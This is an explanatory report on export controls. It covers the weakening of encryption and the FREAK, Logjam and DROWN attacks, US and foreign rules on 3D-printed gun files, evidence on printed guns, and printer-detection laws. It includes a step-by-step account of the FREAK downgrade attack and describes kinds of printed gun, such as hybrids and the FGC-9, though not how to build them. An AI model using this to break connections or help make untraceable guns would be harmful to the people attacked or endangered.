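The problem began with how SSL, later renamed TLS, sets up a connection. Many websites used RSA, a system in which the server's public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that product into its primes can work out the private key and read what people encrypt for that server. Factoring is much faster than trying every possible key, so an RSA key has to be much longer than a DES key to be equally strong. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit DES-style key with a public key of about 650 bits, but the export rules allowed at most 512 bits.

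American servers had to support both the strong encryption in domestic browsers and the weak encryption in export ones. Netscape's designers therefore had the browser send a list of the encryption methods it supported, and the server picked one. By 2015, modern browsers had stopped listing the export methods, and most experts thought almost no servers still accepted them.

In March 2015 researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced an attack they called FREAK. Green's *Attack of the week* explains how it works:

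1. The attacker connects to a server, asks for export encryption, receives a 512-bit key and factors it.
2. A victim's browser later asks the same server for ordinary RSA. The attacker, who controls some point on the route between them, changes the request to export RSA.
3. The server sends its 512-bit key, signed with its genuine long-term key.
4. The browser should refuse a weak key that it never requested. A bug in several widely used programs makes it accept.
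5. The browser uses the weak key to encrypt a secret from which both sides will derive the keys for the rest of the conversation. The attacker decrypts it.
6. Browser and server each check that they have seen the same exchange of messages. The attacker now has the keys to forge these checks, and can read or change everything that follows.

Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored such keys on rented Amazon computers in about seven and a half hours, for $104 each. This would be expensive for a single conversation, but servers running Apache, a popular web server program, created one export key when they started and by default reused it until they restarted. If 10,000 vulnerable visitors passed through the attacker's part of the network in that time, the attack cost about one cent per visitor.

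Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export RSA. On 3 March, 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted it. A week later the figure was 6.5%, largely because companies that host content for many websites, such as Akamai, changed their settings. Among the million most popular domains, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House and the NSA, although Akamai ran the NSA's site.

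A victim also needed a browser with the bug, so these percentages overstate how many connections an attacker could have broken. Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome had the bug, but Firefox did not. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that in the days after the announcement, about 18% of 1.2 million page loads on a test site came from vulnerable software. Adrian warns that the sample was biased and counted some people more than once. By March 2016, the share of trusted servers accepting export RSA had fallen to 1.8%.

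Two months after FREAK, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced Logjam, a similar attack on another way of agreeing a key, the Diffie-Hellman exchange. The two sides share a large prime *p* and a number *g*. One side picks a secret *a* and sends gᵃ mod *p*, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by *p*. The other picks a secret *b* and sends gᵇ mod *p*. Each can then calculate gᵃᵇ mod *p*, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper has to recover *a* or *b* from the numbers sent, which is very hard if *p* is large. The export version limited *p* to 512 bits.

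Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself, so it worked even if the browser had no bug. The server signed its choice of *p* but not its choice of encryption method. An attacker could request the export version in the browser's name, then change the server's reply to name the ordinary one. The signature was still valid, and the browser couldn't tell that the server had selected export encryption. Browsers could protect themselves only by refusing short primes, and most popular browsers had previously accepted 512-bit primes.

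The attacker still had to recover *a* or *b* before the browser gave up waiting. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the full account of Logjam, explains that most of the calculation depends only on the prime *p*. After a week of preparation for one prime, the researchers could break individual connections that used it in about a minute. Two rounds of preparation were enough for 92.3% of the popular sites that accepted the export version, because those sites used one of just two primes. Among the million most popular domains, 8.4% of secure sites were vulnerable. The paper gives two figures for servers with trusted certificates, 3.4% and 4.9%. Of the servers that pass email between providers and offer encryption, 14.8% were vulnerable.

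In 2016 Adrian and others published a third attack, DROWN, which exploited a version of SSL that Netscape had replaced after a year. That version met the export limit by sending all but 40 bits of the key unencrypted. When the attack was announced, a third of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable.

Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its rules before Netscape drafted the 1996 version of SSL. That is probably right, but programmers deserve some of the blame. The government created the need for a weak option, and nobody was responsible for removing it. Programmers added the most common of the weak Logjam primes to Apache in 2005, five years after the rules had changed, and about 564,000 servers with trusted certificates were using it a decade later.

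The Logjam team also estimated that a state could afford the preparation for a 1024-bit prime, which was longer than the export rules had allowed. Preparing for the most common such prime would let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of popular secure sites, and preparing for a second would expose connections to two-thirds of virtual private network servers. The team considers leaked NSA documents consistent with the agency having done this. If it did, much of its access had little to do with export licences, and the controls do not account for everything it could still read.

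### What is still in force

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) summarised the reviews, reports and licences of the 2000 rules, and the system still works in roughly the same way. Exporters have to classify their products. Depending on the type, they either file a yearly list of the products they have classified themselves or submit the product for government review, and some also report their sales. Exports to embargoed destinations such as Iran and North Korea still require a licence.

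Publishers of open-source code face the fewest requirements. Since 2021 they have had to notify the government only if their code uses proprietary or unpublished cryptography. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the controls in the 1990s, thinks the remaining rules may still be unconstitutional, but acknowledges that the government has left these publishers alone for nearly two decades.

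The encryption controls came up again in public debate in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models. EFF objected that the order raised the same free-speech problems as the encryption rules and that other companies were already catching up with Anthropic's Mythos. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) wrote in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that a commercial AI model cannot be contained like enriched uranium. They noted that the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders, much as Cybernetica had advertised its encryption.

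The encryption controls kept weak encryption in ordinary products for years, which gave officials the time they had wanted, so the controls are not evidence that restricting software never works. The NSA gained from every month in which its targets used weak encryption, without anyone having to do anything more. A head start on a model like Mythos, however, is useful only for the repairs that defenders make during it. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts complained that the June order took the best models away from the people doing that work.

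## How governments tried to stop the spread of gun design files

In 2013 the US State Department applied export rules that had once covered encryption to a new kind of munition, the design file for a gun that people could print at home. For five years it barred the company that had published the file from posting it openly online. When the department gave in, a group of states sued to keep the restriction in place. New Jersey also passed its own criminal law. Some foreign governments went further and punished people just for having the files.

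### What the files contain

People who share gun designs usually share several kinds of file together. Computer-aided design (CAD) files hold a model of each part that a user can measure, resize or redesign. Printer-ready files, which regulators call computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files, hold the movements a machine will make, often in a format called G-code. Plain-text and PDF documents explain how to assemble the parts or summarise the gun laws.

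A 3D printer builds a part from thin layers of plastic or metal, while a computer-controlled mill cuts it out of a solid block. Neither machine can work directly from an editable model, so the user first runs the model through a program, often a free one, that converts it into a file of instructions for the machine's movements. The conversion is easy, but regulators later made a legal distinction between editable models and converted files.

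### The Liberator

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation founded by Cody Wilson, began posting files for gun parts in late 2012. In early May 2013 it added the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires a single shot and has no serial number, so police cannot trace it. On 8 May the State Department wrote that the files might be technical data under the arms regulations, and that disclosing such data to foreigners was an export. The department told Defense Distributed to take the files down until it had approval, and the organisation complied. Illegal export can bring a fine of more than $1 million and 20 years in prison.

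By the time the State Department sent its letter, people had downloaded the files "hundreds of thousands of times", according to Judge Edith Jones, who dissented in the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the main appeal in the dispute. Jones put the phrase in quotation marks but did not say who had counted. If a tenth of those downloads produced a lasting copy, tens of thousands of copies already existed.

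The company then asked for commodity jurisdiction rulings, the same procedure that Philip Karn had used for his encryption disk. The Department took nearly two years to rule, and did so a month after the company sued it. It decided that some of the files, but not all, needed a licence. Edith Jones noted that in almost forty years of arms export controls the Department had never taken action against anyone for posting files online. Prosecutors had investigated Phil Zimmermann over PGP but never charged him.

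In court the government argued that the files were functionally equivalent to the weapon. It warned that someone could easily modify a printed gun to get past metal detectors, and that terrorists, assassins or countries under arms embargoes might use the files. The company replied that the Department was imposing a prior restraint on speech. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would let it publish while the case went on.

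In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused the injunction by two votes to one. It compared the harm from two possible mistakes, without deciding whether the files were speech. Wrongly refusing the injunction would take away the company's right to publish for a few years. Wrongly granting it would let the company post new files, which foreign websites would copy and keep available permanently, even if the government won in the end.

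That reasoning makes sense for files nobody had yet seen, but the court could do nothing about the Liberator, which was already on The Pirate Bay, a foreign file-sharing site. The court was mainly guarding against the release of the company's unpublished work, especially the files for its Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that cuts the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle out of metal. The lower receiver is the only part of the rifle that federal law treats as a firearm, and it normally carries the serial number. Buyers can usually get the other parts anonymously.

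Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the whole scheme was unlawful. She wrote that "export" means sending goods abroad, usually for trade, and does not cover an American putting free information on an American website. She accepted that the government could prosecute people who emailed classified data to foreigners or helped them directly. But she argued that a rule against posting anything a foreigner might read would also apply to a hobbyist who explained gunsmithing on a blog. She also mentioned that designs for printable plastic revolvers that fired six or eight shots were already online. The majority answered that the world might be full of small arms but was "not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable firearms" without skill.

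Throughout these years, federal export law did not stop Americans from sharing the files with one another inside the country, printing the guns and keeping them for their own use. They needed a licence only to put the files where foreigners could download them, which in practice meant any open website. The full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing the case, and Learn Export Compliance's *Analysis of Settlement Agreement Reached in 3D Gun Printing Case* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear it on 8 January 2018.

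### Four days in July

The government had won every round of the lawsuit, and in April 2018 its lawyers were still telling the Texas court that the case was about keeping weapons from foreigners who might use them for war or terrorism. Later that month, the government agreed to a settlement that gave Defense Distributed nearly everything it wanted. The State Department would move the files off the Munitions List, lift the controls temporarily while it wrote the new rule, and approve the company's files for release. It also paid $39,581 of the company's costs (WorldECR, 2018). The two sides signed on 29 June, while the public could still comment on the proposed rule, but the agreement became public only on 10 July, the day after comments closed.

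The State Department's *Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Approval of Certain Files for Public Release* (2018), a letter dated 27 July, approved "unlimited distribution" of the files already published, the Ghost Gunner files and a further set of designs. From that day federal law allowed the company to post them worldwide. It left them online for four days, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2018), and in that time people downloaded them thousands of times and began sharing them on other sites.

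Eight states and the District of Columbia sued on 30 July, and eleven more states joined within days. Judge Robert Lasnik of the Western District of Washington blocked the approval on 31 July and extended the block on 27 August (*State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, 2018). The order required the State Department to act as though it had never lifted the controls, so posting the files openly needed a licence again. Lasnik wrote that the files could still be "emailed, mailed, securely transmitted, or otherwise published within the United States".

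The states won this case on procedural grounds. They argued that the Department had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice or obtained the Defense Department's agreement. The Department had also called the files a danger to national security for five years, and Lasnik found nothing in the settlement that explained the reversal. In November 2019 the court held the decision unlawful.

Federal lawyers had also argued that the states had no right to sue, because export rules concern foreign countries and the states were worried about crime at home. Lasnik called this argument "so myopic and restrictive as to be unreasonable". Websites reach readers at home and abroad, so an export rule that kept the files off open websites also made them harder to find within the United States. The rule therefore worked as a weak form of domestic gun control, although Congress had not written it for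 that purpose.

### The move to the Commerce Department

On 23 January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments published two rules that moved most non-automatic guns, and the files for making them, to Commerce's export control list. Officials reasoned that these guns are widely sold in shops and give no critical military advantage. But Commerce's regulations excluded published information, so a person could have freed a gun file from control by posting it online.

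Many of the nearly 3,000 people and groups that commented on the proposal pointed this out. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added the exception for printer-ready files posted online, described in the first section, to the final version, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020). The exception covers only complete guns, frames and receivers, so posting files for ordinary barrels or triggers does not require a licence. Publishing a book of instructions does not require one either. Americans may also pass printer-ready files to one another by hand or by post. The Bureau explained that the danger came from easy, untraceable distribution over the internet, and that a narrow rule on functional files would respect free speech.

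Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia thought the exception too narrow and sued. On 6 March 2020, three days before the rules were due to take effect, Judge Richard Jones of the Western District of Washington ruled in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020). He left the gun files under State Department control and let the rest of the change go ahead. The states had given evidence that printing a gun takes "virtually no expertise" even when the file is in a format the printer cannot read. If so, a rule limited to printer-ready files would miss an editable file that anyone could convert.

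The Bureau tried to close that gap with guidance. According to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), a person also needs a licence before posting any file, including a CAD file, that software can make printer-ready with little or no further input. But the regulation itself, as shown on eCFR in August 2026, still covers only files "ready for insertion". Someone accused of posting an editable design would probably argue that the guidance goes further than the rule.

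In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ended the states' case without deciding whether the move was wise. *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) held, by two votes to one, that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government puts on or takes off the Munitions List, and from reviewing the Commerce Department's decisions on its own list. The bar on reviewing the Munitions List had earlier stopped Karn from challenging the listing of his disk, and now it stopped states that wanted stricter control. Judge Robert Whaley objected in dissent that the new system would escape proper oversight.

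The Commerce rule took effect on 26 May 2021. Since then, the federal government has allowed anyone to post written instructions and Americans to share printer-ready gun files privately with each other, but has required a licence to post those files on an open website. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, quotes the states' view that the move "would effectively deregulate" the files. That is too strong, since a licence requirement remains, but the new rule is easier to get around than the old one.

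### New Jersey and the mailed drives

Export rules don't apply when one American gives a file to another, and New Jersey wanted to fill that gap. In July 2018 its attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for the state's residents by 1 August or be sued for public nuisance and negligence. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Defense Distributed says that the attorney general also urged its internet providers to drop the company. The files were off its website by 31 July. From August it took orders online and mailed customers the files on a USB drive or memory card, which Lasnik's order allowed.

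In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law also forbids unlicensed people to print a gun or gun part. It is much wider than the federal rule:

| | Commerce Department rule | New Jersey law |
|---|---|---|
| Method of sending | Posting on the internet | Any method, including post |
| Files | Printer-ready, or easily converted according to the guidance | Any digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer |
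| Objects | Complete gun, frame or receiver | Also magazines and other components |
| Who may receive them | Anyone, if the sender has a licence to post | Only registered or licensed manufacturers, if in New Jersey |

Under the statute, "distribute" includes displaying, advertising and offering a file as well as sending it. Breaking the law is a second-degree crime, which in New Jersey usually means five to ten years in prison.

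The company stopped mailing drives that month. It went back online in 2020 with a different system, which the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) describes. The company now screens each visitor and sends the files by encrypted transfer to those it accepts, instead of letting visitors download the files themselves. It refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

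This is the clearest effect any of these rules had on the company's conduct. Defense Distributed has an address, a business and officers whom a prosecutor can charge, and it chose to check its customers rather than risk its officers going to prison. Its challenge to the law has so far failed. After a long dispute between courts in Texas and New Jersey over which should hear the case, the Third Circuit dismissed it in February 2026 because the company had not shown that its code counted as speech. In August the company asked the Supreme Court to step in. A New Jersey resident whom the company turns away can still ask a friend in Pennsylvania for a copy. The friend would break New Jersey law by sending it, but the state could prosecute only if it found out.

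### Punishing the person who has the file

Some other American states also target people who distribute the files. Delaware passed a similar ban on distribution in 2021. California relies on civil lawsuits, in which officials can seek penalties from people who distribute gun-making code to those without the right licence.

Since 2015, the Firearms Act in New South Wales, Australia, has made it an offence to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. People with official authorisation are exempt. The prosecution does not have to prove that the person owned a printer or meant to make anything. Singapore also banned possessing such blueprints without authorisation, in a law passed in 2021.

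Canada's 2023 version is narrower. It bans possessing the data *for the purpose* of making or trafficking a gun without authority, an offence punishable by up to ten years in prison.

A possession offence avoids the problem of foreign websites because it applies wherever the file came from. However, a file on a home computer gives no outward sign, so police will probably find most of them while searching for something else, such as printed gun parts or drugs. Prosecutors can then bring another charge, or act before anyone has printed anything. The offence may also deter people who are merely curious. That is useful if some of them would have gone on to print a gun, but it harms journalists, researchers and hobbyists who would not have done so. Canada's test of purpose protects the curious, but prosecutors will find purpose hardest to prove when a suspect has only the file, which is when the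 offence would be most useful.

### Why the copies survived

Nearly all of the federal effort concerned one publisher. The State Department could threaten Defense Distributed because the company was in Texas and published under its own name. It could not put the same pressure on The Pirate Bay or the thousands of people who already had the files. Their copies were as good as the original, and the takedown did not change that. When the controls lapsed in July 2018, people copied the files again over four days. Lasnik's order could not undo that copying, since it bound only the government and its agreement with the company.

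The government could not stop new designers either. The designers of the plastic revolvers that Edith Jones mentioned did not need anything from Defense Distributed. The company had shown that a printed gun could work, and the press had covered the Liberator widely, so others knew what to try. The government's letter may have added to the publicity, as the investigation of Zimmermann seems to have done for PGP.

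The State Department had more success restricting files that only Defense Distributed had. According to the Fifth Circuit, the company posted no new files after the May 2013 letter while it waited for permission. Its Ghost Gunner files, for milling the metal receiver of a far more capable weapon than the Liberator, therefore stayed off its website at least until the settlement five years later. The delay lasted because the company was the only one with the files and was willing to ask first, neither of which was true of the people sharing the Liberator files.

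## Whether restricting gun files changed the supply of printed guns

No study has isolated the effect of gun-file restrictions on the number of printed guns. A researcher would need to know how many printed guns a place had before and after a restriction, and nobody kept that record. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which traces guns for American police, improved its system for reporting printed guns only in August 2024, according to its *Privately Made Firearms*. Files also cross borders easily, so comparing a state that has a ban with one that doesn't is unreliable. The remaining evidence is indirect and concerns how much the file matters to someone making a gun, how many printed guns police find, and how well other kinds of control have worked.

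### What a maker needs besides the file

The term "printed gun" covers three quite different types of weapon. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024), the best independent study, covers 186 cases worldwide from 2014 to August 2023 and sorts the guns by how much of each was printed. Some cases involved more than one type, and in others the type was unknown.

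| Type | What the maker adds | Does the law control the added parts? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully printed | Small household items | No | 14 |
| Hybrid | Ordinary metal parts not made for guns | No | 64 |
| Printed frame or receiver | Factory-made gun parts | Mostly not in the US, but often in Europe | 87 |

Anyone could get the file for the Liberator, a fully printed single-shot gun, but it was hardly worth making because it broke after a few rounds. Even Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) calls it more of a theoretical threat than a practical one.

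Around 2020 designers began to release hybrid guns that were semi-automatic and far more durable. One of them, the FGC-9, appeared in 46 of the 64 hybrid cases. Printed frames also improved. US federal law generally controls only the frame or receiver, so an American who prints that part can buy the rest without a background check, and the finished gun can perform as well as one from a factory. German and Swiss law also controls barrels and other main parts, which makes this harder, and makers in Europe and Australia have mostly turned to hybrids. Rueben Dass, a researcher who tracks these weapons, told the Australian broadcaster SBS that offenders there choose hybrids because they need no regulated components.

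Printers are no longer much of an obstacle. A reliable basic model costs about $250, and the number of printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, according to an industry figure quoted in Lieb (2026), *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*. Making a gun also takes less skill than it did, because online groups test designs, improve the instructions and help beginners. Everytown describes a 14-year-old in Detroit who ran a gun-making business from home. Ammunition remains more of an obstacle, because 3D printers do not replace factory cartridges, which require a permit to buy in much of Europe.

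How much a gun file helps depends on who wants the gun. An American adult who can pass a background check gains little, because buying a gun is easier. A teenager or a person with a felony conviction gains more, but can also look for a stolen gun or an illegal seller. The file probably helps most in a country that controls every important gun part, where a hybrid design can get around those controls. Files have become more useful as designs have improved since the State Department ordered Defense Distributed to take the Liberator down.

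### What police have found

The largest American count covers what ATF calls privately made firearms and the press calls ghost guns. These are guns made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer, usually without a serial number. Police recovered and traced 1,629 of them in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. Most of the early ones were pistols built from kits, and the total does not separate these from printed guns. It also includes conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun but cannot fire anything by themselves. These made up 5,816 of the 2023 total.

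Gun-control groups stress the seventeenfold rise in this count. *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* (Weingarten, 2025), published by a gun-rights organisation, stresses that privately made guns were only 5.4% of all guns traced in 2023. Both figures are correct, but neither measures printed guns specifically.

Everytown's collection of police data from 20 American cities is the usual source for printed guns alone. WUFT (2025) reported that those cities recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Even after this tenfold rise, the 2024 figure was only about 16 per city, a small share of all the guns recovered. Some of the rise may come from officers learning to recognise printed guns, which ATF gives as one reason for the growth in its own count.

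Counts by country vary even more with the definition. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found 70 cases in the United States, 40 in Canada and 15 in Australia, which gives Canada about five times the American rate per head. A trade-press tally, *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady Yet Lower Than 2023*, counted 342 arrests worldwide from 2013 to mid-2024, including 126 in the United States, with Canada not far behind. Dass has recorded 392 incidents in Australia alone since 2013, including seizures, discoveries and alleged or attempted use, which is 26 times as many as Schaufelbühl and colleagues found there. His count extends later, but a gap that large must also reflect what each researcher counted as a case and how thoroughly each one searched.

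One person or one large seizure can also distort the totals. In 2024 police in New York State recovered more than 100 printed guns from one man. Another person turned in printed guns and parts at an American gun buyback, where police pay for unwanted weapons, and claimed to have earned $21,000 in gift cards for about $50 of materials. ATF traced 998 privately made guns to North Dakota in 2022 and 2023, more than to the District of Columbia, but most were probably conversion devices from one or two large seizures.

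Schaufelbühl and colleagues relied on news reports, social media and police statements, and think that only a fraction of cases become public. Much of the difference between countries may come from how often cases are publicized. RSIS's *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* makes a similar point about far-right cases. Europe had 46% of those in its data, with Britain especially prominent, but British cases may just be reported more often.

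Of the 186 known cases, 164 were police seizures, and in only eight did anyone fire a printed gun, deliberately or accidentally. The best-known crime came later, in December 2024, when a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, with a homemade pistol that had a printed frame and silencer. In 2020 Steven Carrillo, a member of an American anti-government movement, fitted a printed conversion device to a rifle, shot dead a federal security officer and later killed a second officer. In Finland, police seized four printed guns from a neo-Nazi group whose members had fired at an African family's mailbox.

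Everytown also lists the 2019 attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and says the attacker carried at least one gun with printed parts. Schaufelbühl and colleagues investigated early reports that the attacker had used such guns and concluded that the reports were wrong. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism, counted at least 80 cases worldwide of young people possessing, making or selling printed guns between 2018 and August 2025.

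### Serial numbers for kits

Gun kits give the best evidence on whether controls work better at a step other than file sharing. A kit contained most of a gun's parts, including a frame or receiver that the buyer had to finish at home. Online sellers treated kits as parts rather than firearms and shipped them without serial numbers or background checks. An ATF rule that took effect in August 2022 classed many kits as firearms, so their sellers had to meet the same requirements as other gun dealers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025.

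The number of privately made guns that police recovered rose by 41% in 2022 and by 1% in 2023, the first full year of the rule. In California, which also tightened its own law in 2022, police recovered 37% fewer ghost guns from crimes in 2025 than in 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The governor's office published those figures to promote its record, and gun crime in general was falling, so the rules do not explain the whole change. But regulators could find the kit sellers, which were businesses that shipped physical goods.

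Everytown argues that people who can no longer buy kits are switching to printers. The timing fits, although better designs and cheaper printers would have increased printing anyway. California's ghost gun total, which includes printed guns, should not have fallen so far if everyone had switched.

The kit rule does not stop a person from printing a frame at home for personal use. By July 2025, however, five states required serial numbers on homemade frames and receivers, and six explicitly banned unlicensed people from printing guns, according to Everytown. Everytown supports these laws but admits that they are very hard to enforce because people make the guns in private.

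### Taking files down and suing publishers

Private companies can remove gun files without a law requiring it. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found that when YouTube and Reddit tightened their policies, the printed-gun community moved to other file-sharing and chat services. An earlier study led by Schaufelbühl, *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*, found more than 1,000 different designs at about 2,100 places online, including Google Drive and the programming site GitHub.

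That study also found that the number of new designs fell in 2017 and 2018, began to grow in 2019 and surged in 2021 and 2022. This growth started while the State Department still required a licence to post the files openly, so the looser Commerce rule of May 2021 cannot have set it off. By then most new designs were for printed frames or hybrids.

In March 2025 the Manhattan district attorney asked Creality, a Chinese manufacturer, to remove gun designs from its cloud service and to build detection into its printers. Creality was a sensible choice because it had made 58 of the 106 printers that Schaufelbühl's team found in the cases it studied.

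California, which relies on civil suits against people who distribute gun-making code, widened its gun-making laws again in 2025. One publisher's challenge, *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu* (2026), has so far been unsuccessful. A federal court in Florida followed the Third Circuit's reasoning in the New Jersey case and found too little evidence that the code was expressive. Civil suits, like criminal charges, do little to stop someone who posts anonymously from abroad.

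### Printers that refuse gun parts

New York and California have turned to regulating 3D printers. New York passed the first law of this kind in 2026, and California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, sponsored by Everytown, on 26 September. A printer that checks each job can block a gun part no matter where the file came from or how many copies are in circulation. Companies that filter a hosted model's answers also intervene at the moment of use.

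The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes two components in the June version of the bill. A detection algorithm would compare each file with a library of known gun designs, including altered copies, and flag any match. A control process would then keep the printer from starting any job the algorithm had not cleared. A manufacturer could build the check into the printer or make the printer accept jobs only from one approved program. The second option would shut out the independent and open-source software that many hobbyists use.

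State standards would set acceptable rates of false alarms and missed guns, and could not require the algorithm to catch every gun. Selling a printer without the technology could bring a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Disabling the technology to make guns would be a crime.

Software meant to detect gun parts would likely raise false alarms. Kerry Stevenson, who writes for the 3D-printing site Fabbaloo, argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026) that gun parts often have the same shape as harmless objects, and gives a model of a hand drill as an example. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) raises the question of how software would tell a gun barrel from a tube.

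Even an accurate detector could raise mostly false alarms, because gun parts must be a tiny share of what people print. Suppose 100 of every million print jobs are gun parts, and the detector catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million jobs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. To make even half the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. A detector that flags only close matches to known files could probably achieve that rate, but it would miss new designs.

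Gun parts are harder for printers to recognise than banknotes, which supporters cite as a precedent because makers of colour printers already block their printing. A banknote has a fixed design, to which central banks can add marks for machines to recognise, while gun designers can change a part's shape and have good reason to do so.

The California Rifle & Pistol Association says the law would raise the price of 3D printers and harm small businesses and hobbyists, while criminals would use altered files or buy printers in other states. It also objects on Second Amendment grounds. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) calls the plan unworkable and warns of risks to privacy, speech and consumer rights. Both groups oppose such rules in general, but the objection about evasion does not depend on their politics. Everytown has itself said that lawmakers need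 to deal with the printers people already own. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the law exempts those printers.

California's main requirement may never take effect. Late amendments delayed it until ASTM, an international standards body, acts. The state's Department of Justice then has two years to adopt performance standards, according to Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way*, and manufacturers get time to comply after that. Moms Demand Action, part of Everytown, presents the delay as a way to protect legitimate users. Stevenson thinks reliable detection is impossible and that ASTM will therefore never produce a standard, and calls the law "effectively neutered".

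### Friction or symbolism

Critics of file bans can point out that the files stayed easy to get. By the formula in the first section, even perfect enforcement against one publisher stops very few people, because nearly everyone looking for the files can get them elsewhere. New South Wales has punished possession of the files since 2015, yet reported incidents in Australia have risen sharply since 2020. Everytown, which supports the bans, concedes that dedicated lawbreakers will still find the files.

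Making gun files harder to find could plausibly deter less dedicated people. A curious 15-year-old may give up if the first few searches lead nowhere, and the bans give websites a reason to take files down. The number of teenagers in the records suggests that this would matter. But nobody has measured how many people give up, and the number of young people caught with printed guns rose every year from 2021 to 2024.

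A ban on gun files also gives prosecutors a charge to bring, though they have often had others. According to ATF, a Wisconsin man with a felony conviction who printed guns in a basement received 46 months in prison for illegal possession, and an Ohio man received 71 months for dealing in guns and possessing illegal weapons. Schaufelbühl and colleagues list only one conviction for possessing the files, in England, but their search terms favoured cases involving a gun or gun part.

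On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed their negotiating position on a directive that would set minimum definitions and penalties for firearms crimes and would cover 3D printing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tougher fight against firearms trafficking, targeting 3D-printed weapons* (2026). They still have to negotiate the text with the European Parliament.

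## When courts treat computer code as speech

New Jersey's ban on sharing gun files has survived a federal appeal, but the judges did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. They stopped at *coverage*, the question of whether the First Amendment applies to the code at all. If it does, a court then considers *protection*, the question of whether the rule passes the relevant test, such as intermediate or strict scrutiny.

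Even if the First Amendment applies, the government can still win by justifying its restriction. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied when it upheld the TikTok law, and Judge Richey did the same in the case over Philip Karn's encryption disk. If the First Amendment does not apply, the free-speech case ends, and the legislature needs only a rational reason for its rule and does not have to show that the rule works. People who say that their conduct is expressive must show that the First Amendment applies to it, and the government must then justify the restriction.

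### A student's cipher

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle partly to show that export law made an absurd distinction. The law controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output from which nobody can work out the input. Snuffle used such a function to build a cipher, but Bernstein's code left the function out, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

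He described the method in a paper with equations, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and in English instructions for programming a computer to use it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. After he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the English instructions.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority that the First Amendment covered encryption source code as cryptographers used it. Programmers write source code for other people to read, and a computer cannot run it until a program called a compiler has translated it into object code. Cryptographers had told the court that they used source code to express their ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

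Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, used square roots as an example. The square root of *X* is the number that gives *X* when multiplied by itself, but that definition doesn't explain how to find it. Abelson described an ancient method that he credited to Heron of Alexandria: make a guess, divide *X* by it, average the guess and the result, and repeat with the average as the new guess. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Abelson also wrote the method as a few lines of code, which a programmer can read as easily as the English and which must state exactly when a guess is good enough.

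The government accepted that cryptographers used code in this way, but argued that code differed from a blueprint or a recipe because it could control a computer without conveying any information to the user. Fletcher replied that source code cannot control a computer directly. She also rejected the idea that "one drop" of function could cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not allow the government to require licenses for speech.

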